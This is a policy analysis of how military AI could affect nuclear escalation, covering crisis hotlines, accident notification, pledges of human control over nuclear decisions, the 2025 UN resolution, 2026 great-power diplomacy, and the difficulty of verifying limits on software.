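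We can only guess how close the two countries came to nuclear war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) cites the conflict as evidence of serious escalation risks. That is reasonable, given that two nuclear powers were bombing each other, but it does not establish that either government was considering a nuclear strike. Some commentators saw the attack on Nur Khan as a threat to Pakistan's nuclear command, but the base also houses transport and refuelling aircraft, which are ordinary targets in a conventional war. Whatever India intended, the attack is a good example of the ambiguity that worries Acton.

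There is also no good public evidence that AI made either side escalate. Both countries had missiles and aircraft within minutes of each other's bases, which is enough to explain why the fighting grew quickly.

The use of AI in the Iran campaign is better documented than its effects. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran, and that putting AI into nuclear operations is clearly a lower priority for it at present. We cannot infer from the use of AI how much faster the campaign moved, or whether American leaders had trouble following it.

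By November 2026 the United States and Iran had settled into what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. AI-assisted planning had evidently not produced a quick victory, which is weak evidence against the fear that AI will make conventional defeats very fast. The war is almost no evidence about nuclear escalation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use when its forces came under attack.

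### Before a crisis

A government can do most of the useful work before a crisis, starting with its own forces, which need nobody else's agreement.

**Exclusion rules** come first because the later steps depend on them. They list the forces and places that commanders may not attack, or even approach closely, without the leader's personal approval. These would include missile submarines and the waters they patrol, warhead stores, early-warning radars and satellites, and command posts. The rules should apply to cyber operations as well as bombing. Targeting software can enforce part of the list by leaving those targets out of its proposals, but it cannot protect a launcher that it misidentifies as an ordinary truck.

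**Target reviews** deal with cases the list misses. The reviewers should include someone who knows the rival's nuclear forces and whose job does not depend on the number of targets destroyed. They need to ask how a strike would look to the rival, which may not know what the attacker was aiming at. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) also recommends using AI to make American satellites and networks more resilient. A rival has less reason to attack them in a conventional war if the attack would achieve little.

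**Limits on autonomous vehicles** should cover where they may go, what they may follow and what they do when they lose contact. For example, a drone could return to a fixed point after an hour without orders instead of continuing its mission. Each vehicle should keep a record of its instructions and movements so its owner can quickly find out what went wrong.

**Agreements with rivals** take longest. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. The two countries reached that agreement in only two rounds of talks, according to The Space Review, and it did not directly limit the size or weapons of either navy.

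According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement normally requires each side to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and meet every year to review the agreement. In 1973 they also promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships. The agreement is a typical confidence-building measure, an arrangement that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Horowitz thinks it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

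Under the new agreement, states would share information about vehicles that use AI, especially those they deploy, and tell each other about accidents. Horowitz acknowledges that nobody can see from outside how much of a vehicle's behaviour is autonomous, and that sharing information could reveal what a system can do or help a rival make its own more reliable. The agreement would therefore work best in peacetime, when states have less to hide.

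The idea is at an early stage. Founders Pledge, which published *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. One participant in the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for agreeing on basic guidelines now, while the shape of future military AI is still uncertain. Perry World House argues that current agreements will stay relevant for years, even as the technology advances, because armed forces adopt AI slowly.

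A simpler start would be to extend existing rules for crewed ships and aircraft to uncrewed ones. A rule against dumping fuel on a drone or sailing across its path does not require anyone to disclose software, or even to know whether a person is in control. Such a rule would have applied to the Black Sea case. The Russian pilot approached deliberately, so an agreement about software accidents would not have covered it. SIPRI notes that many naval incidents, such as deliberate blocking by ships, fall between accident and attack, and suggests sorting incidents by type to match each with a suitable response.

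### During a crisis

Once a crisis begins, a government could take four steps, roughly in this order:

1. **Open the hotline early.** Officials should use it while they still have only routine matters to discuss, so that both sides know who will answer and how long a reply takes.
2. **Give notice of launches.** Under an agreement of 1988, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. In a crisis, a government should also postpone any test it can. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 shows that a notice is useful only if it reaches the radar crews.
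3. **Pause where nuclear forces are involved.** After an accident or an unexplained attack, leaders could stop operations near the rival's nuclear forces for a few hours. They should decide in advance who can order this and how the order will reach autonomous vehicles.
4. **Identify an accident as an accident.** The message should give the time and place, say what went wrong and what the sender is doing about it, and offer something the rival can check.

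India and Pakistan had trouble with the last step in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it was an accident, which would be far too long in a crisis. The two countries had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover cruise missiles.

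A rival may not believe the message, since a government that attacked deliberately might also claim it was an accident. Horowitz points out that such a claim is especially hard to disprove when software is involved. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a drone strike was accidental. If governments always claim an accident when there was one, and 90 per cent of deliberate attackers make the same claim, hearing it should raise the rival's estimate only to 63 per cent.

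Actions are more convincing. Suppose the sender also withdraws every drone of that type from the area. If 80 per cent of honest governments would do this, but only 10 per cent of attackers would because they still need their drones, the rival's estimate that the sender is honest should rise to 92 per cent. Planners should therefore make sure they can ground one type of vehicle without crippling the whole force.

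### The channels between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

In June 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the hotlines between Washington and Moscow still worked. He also said Russia would not dismantle what remained of its strategic-stability arrangements with the United States, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). Those arrangements may include the launch notifications, which do not depend on New START and which Russia promised in 2023 to continue. But the two countries had no dialogue on strategic stability, Ryabkov said that same month, according to RT's *Рябков заявил об отсутствии диалога России и США по стратегической стабильности* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the same situation in August. The two governments can therefore exchange urgent messages, but their officials have had little recent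 practice in discussing what those messages might mean.

Washington and Beijing have the opposite problem. They meet more often but are less able to rely on reaching each other in an emergency. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Military contacts recovered over the following year, Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, which Robertson (2024) described in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* as the first breakdown in a year. Beijing chose not to talk in both cases, even though no equipment had failed.

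Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries improved in 2026. The commander of China's Eastern Theatre, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, held a first bilateral meeting with the US Pacific commander, in Canada, according to *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么* (2026). Later in September, Chinese state television said that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Sputnik, *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis*, 2026). By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

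U.S. and Chinese officers also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss more channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) confirms the meeting. They met again in Shanghai two weeks later to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These meetings are useful, but they do not guarantee that Beijing will answer a call after a collision.

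Russia and China have exchanged launch notifications under a 2009 agreement, which they extended in 2020 for ten years. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Russia and China promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), names no channel for the dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable.

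The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed a shared hotline called CATALINK. Each leader would have a simple, rugged device called a Puck that sends text messages within minutes. Software called the Broker would route each message through an always-on network that uses several radio frequencies, so messages could get through even if some links failed. The institute wants the technology to be open source, which would let rivals inspect it instead of trusting whoever built it. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) presents an early version as an addition to existing hotlines.

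A shared network could connect all nine nuclear-armed states without the 36 separate hotlines they would otherwise need for each to reach every other. Many pairs have no hotline. The European Leadership Network, which has worked on the project, considers the network ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the two governments funding the project through 2027 are Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons.

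CATALINK would help most if a war had destroyed satellites and cables, or if the states had no other direct line of communication. It would not have helped in February 2023, because the minister who refused a telephone call could also have ignored a text. It is better suited to a conventional war that escalates over hours or days than to a missile warning that leaves a leader ten minutes to decide.

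### When safety weakens deterrence

A government may not want all of these protections, because some of the dangers they remove also deter its rivals. In the earlier case of 100 DF-26 launchers, for example, an attacker afraid of hitting the 30 nuclear ones might leave all 100 alone. Uncertainty about which launchers are nuclear would protect the 70 conventional ones, and their owner would lose that protection by separating the two kinds.

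Exclusion rules, which put nuclear forces off limits to attack, can give a rival more reason to mix nuclear and conventional weapons. If the United States announced that it would never attack anything with a nuclear role, a rival could protect its whole missile force by putting a few nuclear warheads in every unit. A government could avoid this by keeping its list of excluded targets secret, but a secret list reassures no one. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to keep the full list secret but, during a war, tell the rival privately that it is avoiding particular sites.

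Pausing attacks puts a country that relies on speed at a disadvantage. If Taiwan's defence depended on destroying an invasion fleet in the first day, a six-hour pause could decide the war. Limiting the pause to the area around nuclear forces reduces this disadvantage, unless the rival has based those forces near the invasion ports.

A weaker state may want its rival to fear that events will get out of control. Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." Pakistan, for instance, has smaller conventional forces than India and benefits if India is unsure how far it can safely go. Perfect communication would remove some of that uncertainty and might encourage India to go further.

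Chinese officials have long made a similar complaint about rules for encounters at sea, which they think make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. This view also helps explain why Beijing cuts off military talks when it is angry. If American commanders doubt that anyone will answer their calls, they may be more careful, but an accident that happens while communication is cut off will be much harder to contain.

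Suppose a working hotline cuts the chance that a confrontation leads to nuclear war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The hotline would then reduce the total risk unless it led governments to enter at least twice as many confrontations. Nobody has measured this effect, but a doubling seems unlikely, since leaders rarely start a confrontation just because they have a hotline. Even a government that values some ambiguity about its weapons therefore has a strong reason to keep hotlines open, because it can answer a call about a stray drone without saying which of its missiles are nuclear.

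## Agreeing on limits with rivals

Hotlines help two governments deal with an accident after it happens, but they do not limit what either side lets software do beforehand. A mistaken launch by one side could destroy both countries, so each has an interest in how the other uses AI.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not legally binding, and the two governments did not agree on how to verify it.

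France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, uses almost the same words. Pakistan and those three countries were among the states that endorsed it, according to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

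More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative of 2023, but China and Russia do not. An early version included the promise about nuclear decisions. The final text left it out but still calls on states to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch it off. Neither the Blueprint nor the Declaration is legally binding.

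Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore officially endorsed human control in some form. In two more, Russia and India, the support voiced publicly comes from experts. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian specialists, and they also cite retired Indian officers who have argued for human oversight. Such views may show what a government would accept, but they do not commit it to anything.

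### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands "human control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, even when they use the word "demands".

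The United Nations General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

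| State | Official support for human control | Vote on the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, 2024 Blueprint, statement with China | Against |
| Britain | 2022 paper, 2024 Blueprint | Against |
| France | 2022 paper, 2024 Blueprint | Against |
| China | Statement with the United States | Abstained |
| Pakistan | 2024 Blueprint | Did not oppose it |
| India | None in public | Did not oppose it |
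| Russia | None in public | Against |
| Israel | None in public | Against |
| North Korea | None in public | Against |

The United States, Britain and France voted against a principle they had already endorsed. They may have objected to the details, since the resolution covers whole command systems and describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. The United States also distrusts UN oversight of AI. On the same day, it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The vote therefore suggests that these governments will not let states without nuclear weapons set the terms, but it is poor evidence that they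 want to automate nuclear decisions.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026, but by early December there was no clear sign of a successor resolution. In November, a committee approved Russia's own resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but its text excludes military uses, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports.

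### What changed in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the P5) still hold their own irregular talks, which began in 2010. France, which currently chairs these talks, wanted the five to discuss reducing strategic risks. They met in New York in October, but none of them has described the results, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

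Presidents Trump and Xi made a little more progress. In May, Trump proposed capping American, Russian and Chinese warheads and said Xi responded very positively, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). At a meeting in September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Xi urged safeguards at the meeting to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

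Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent's fuller statement that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) This goes further than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional weapons. But it rests on one official's spoken account, nobody has defined "major", and neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

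The written declaration that Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". All the P5 states had endorsed that sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

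On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue this through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 could be a useful forum because six of its members have nuclear weapons, but the proposal concerns AI in general and has not yet changed any nuclear policy.

None of this created a legal obligation. The year's main gains were the AI channel, the promised dialogue and some evidence that the idea of human control still had support after a change of American president.

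### Why "human control" is hard to define

Leaders can easily endorse human control, because no government says publicly that it wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and endorsing the principle does not require anyone to change a procedure. Su and colleagues find broad agreement on the principle but note that states have not specified which actions need human oversight.

Even basic terms such as "human control" are unclear. A person is usually "in the loop" if software has to wait for their approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. A government could call either arrangement human control, but if the officer were distracted for a minute, the first would prevent a launch and the second would allow one.

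States also mean different things by NC3. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications in command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, and directing forces. If the two governments promised to keep NC3 under human control, their promises could cover different systems.

The existing promises also differ in scope. The table applies three of them to four possible uses of AI. The wording of the promises is ambiguous, so some of the answers are only the most natural reading.

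| Use of AI | Biden–Xi, 2024 | France, Britain and US, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A leader launches because of the software's false warning | Allowed | A person must take part in the warning | People must oversee the warning system |
| Software cuts a line that carries launch orders | Probably allowed | A person must take part | People must oversee the network |
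| Software finds mobile launchers for a conventional attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row may matter most in practice, because AI already helps American nuclear forces interpret information. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of those forces, who stated in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to their mission. A promise that covers only the final decision does not apply to this use of AI.

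Time is another difficulty. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said after the fighting of May 2025 that Pakistan had had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person who approves a launch that quickly satisfies the Biden–Xi wording but has little time to question the evidence. Long travel times also pose a problem. A person might order the launch of Russia's Poseidon torpedo after careful thought, but the weapon could then travel for two days, perhaps with no way to recall it.

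A useful definition would therefore need to set conditions. For example, it could require that at least two people approve any launch, that they see evidence that did not all pass through the same software, and that they have a minimum time to consider it and the right to refuse. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements have to turn the principle into operational safeguards. But a state that relies on launch on warning could not promise its leader 20 minutes to decide when it expects to have 10. The stricter the definition, the more it restricts a country's plans for using its forces, which helps explain why governments prefer a vague one.

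### What China and Russia want

Some Chinese experts share the worry about losing control. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar who wrote in the Chinese magazine *People's Tribune* that in an emergency, people would doubt the decisions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems. Other Chinese writing focuses on the danger from surveillance. In a 2018 Tsinghua University report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng say that China and Russia increasingly fear technology that could track their mobile launchers and so threaten their ability to retaliate.

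None of the promises in the table addresses that fear. Even if a person in Washington approved every American strike on Chinese launchers, the strikes would be just as effective. So China can sincerely support human control and still see little reason to feel safer. It may also want to keep the option of launching on warning, which a strict minimum decision time could take away. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force officer, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

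China's government has been more consistent about numbers. SpaceWar reports that one official called it "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks when its arsenal is so much smaller. The last formal US–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that before the Shenzhen meeting Xi did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He may have been signalling a change in position, or he may only have been polite to his guests.

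Russia has said less about AI in nuclear command. Its diplomat Dmitry Chumakov described the November resolution as support for countries that want to develop their technology without "diktat" from certain states and companies. Russian opposition also weakened the result of UN talks on autonomous weapons that month, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), although the participants committed to developing regulations by 2028. Moscow seems to object more to limits that others might impose than to human control itself. It has also said that further progress on nuclear risks depends on a change in American support for Ukraine, so good wording about AI may not be enough to secure an agreement.

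### What a rival can check

Arms-control treaties traditionally limited objects that inspectors could count. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and each side could see the other's silos by satellite. Limits on software are much harder to verify.

**The software is hidden.** A command post that launches automatically may look exactly like one that waits for an officer. If one of 200 components in a country's NC3 contained forbidden software, inspectors who examined ten at random would have a 5 per cent chance of choosing that component. They would have to examine 190 for a 95 per cent chance, and they would still not see any component the state had not declared.

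A government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. Inspectors could then confirm that a computer was still running the same version without reading the program. But software changes quickly, and each legitimate update would need a new fingerprint. The fingerprint also would not reveal what the program does or whether another computer is performing a task the agreement forbids.

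Limits on AI in nuclear launch systems are hard to verify because those systems are secret. To show that software cannot launch a missile, a government might have to reveal how its launch orders travel. Inspectors could learn enough to block those orders in a war, so even an honest state would have a good reason to refuse inspection. Even full access might not settle the question, because nobody can reliably predict everything a large AI model will do by examining it.

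Agreements can instead focus on what people do around the software.

| Promise | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures: two people must approve any launch | The written rules, and whether exercises follow them | Secret exceptions for wartime |
| Exercises: officers practise rejecting false alarms | How officers act when observers are present | How they would act in a real crisis |
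| Staffing: command posts always have a crew | Declared posts, through visits at short notice | Undeclared posts, and whether the crew would ever refuse |
| Test standards: no software enters service untested | The test method and a summary of results | Whether the tested version is the one in use |
| Software: no automatic launch mode | Almost nothing | Whether the mode exists, and whether it is on |

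Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than in many other areas. It points out that much military AI comes from private companies, so some of the methods for testing it are already public. An agreement on test standards could refer to those methods without requiring either state to describe a classified program.

The dispute over nuclear tests shows how strict governments can be about verification. The United States accuses China of setting off an explosion in 2020 equal to ten tons of TNT, about 1/1,500 the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. At a UN event in October 2026, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw argued that monitors cannot verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. If Washington rejects the test ban because monitors might miss a very small explosion, even though explosions shake the ground, it is unlikely to accept a treaty on software that leaves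 no trace.

### Whether promises bind only the careful

An unverifiable promise can be useful for three reasons, despite the common objection that a careful government would keep people in charge of launches anyway and a reckless one would sign and then cheat. The objection is largely true of a government that is determined to automate its launches in secret.

First, an automated launch system can't frighten a rival who doesn't know about it, so a leader who wants to make threats with one has to announce it and openly break the promise. A state could still build a secret system like the Soviet Perimeter, but using automation to coerce rivals would have worse consequences for that state, particularly if other states have agreed on penalties in advance.

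Second, careful states also make mistakes. Suppose two rivals each have a 2 per cent chance per decade of launching by mistake because of faulty software, for a total of about 4 per cent. If only the careful one halves its risk by improving its procedures, the total falls to about 3 per cent. A promise could encourage that improvement by giving officers and legislators a standard to cite when someone proposes a risky shortcut.

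Third, a country loses little by keeping some promises even if its rival cheats. For example, a country with survivable forces and a plan for succession loses almost no deterrence by giving up automatic launch. The objection is much stronger for promises to give up a real military advantage, such as the ability to track launchers or disable a command network.

Unverified promises can also do harm if governments trust them too much. A state that stopped protecting its NC3 because its rival had promised not to attack it would be worse off than with no agreement. Governments should therefore maintain their own precautions even when they have such promises.

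### Which agreements to seek first

The table ranks six proposals from 1 (best) to 6. The ranking is a judgement based on what governments have already accepted and on how much each agreement would do to prevent a nuclear war.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Matching declarations of human control | 1 | 6 |
| No AI-triggered launch | 2 | 4 |
| Exchanges on testing and failures | 3 | 3 |
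| Regular reports and audits | 4 | 5 |
| No interference with NC3 | 5 | 2 |
| Wider arms control | 6 | 1 |

The easiest agreements are generally the least valuable, so it makes sense to use them as steps towards harder ones.

**Matching declarations** from the United States, China and Russia would mainly add an official promise from Russia, which has not made one. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) proposed that all three countries commit to meaningful human control and open senior channels on AI and nuclear risk. They would gain more by adopting the 2022 wording, which covers the information a leader receives, than by repeating the Biden–Xi statement.

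**A ban on AI-triggered launch** is a more precise limit. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient. He proposes a formal commitment, ideally binding, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. One simple firebreak would be a physical gap between the AI and the launch equipment, so the AI could send output to a screen but only a person could enter the launch code. The ban ranks fourth for value because few governments seem tempted by automatic launch and it would not stop a person from launching on a false warning.

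**Exchanges on testing and failures** are probably the best next step, because they address warning and advice as well as launch. They would fit well in the AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. Experts could compare how they test software and how they train officers to reject false alarms, without sharing code. They could also describe old failures with natural causes. Sunlight apparently caused a false alarm from a Soviet satellite in 1983 and could affect any country's satellites in the same way. A government could safely describe such a problem once it had fixed it. Because a rival could plant misleading examples in the data it shares, it would be safer to use shared recordings only for extra tests and not to train software.

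**Regular reports** are feasible if each country reviews its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the three states each promise to hold periodic fail-safe reviews. They could then exchange short summaries. Even an incomplete report can be informative. If a large force averages three notable, independent software failures a year, the chance of none in two years is about one in 400, so a rival would have good reason to doubt a report of none. **Audits** by foreign inspectors are much less likely, for the same reasons that software is hard to verify.

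**A promise not to interfere with NC3** would be more valuable, because it could make governments less tempted to delegate or automate a launch. But governments would still want to spy on these networks, so they could start with a narrower promise not to disable each other's nuclear warning and command systems, in peacetime or in a conventional war. Neither side could verify that the other was keeping it, but an attack that was discovered would at least break a clear rule.

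**Wider arms control** would help the most because it can reduce states' reasons to automate or launch early. Kimball also recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders time to exercise the control they promise. Limits on missile defences and first-strike weapons would address China's fears more directly than any rule about software.

These limits are also the hardest to negotiate, and their value depends on the details. Before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said China was offering to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 nuclear weapons. The United States has a usable stockpile of 3,700 warheads, of which 1,770 are deployed, and about 1,340 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. It could reach 2,000 by giving up the retired warheads and taking the rest from storage. All the deployed warheads would then remain, so Chinese leaders would have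 no more time to decide whether to launch than they have now. A cut in deployed warheads would reduce the threat of a first strike and therefore China's need to launch on warning.
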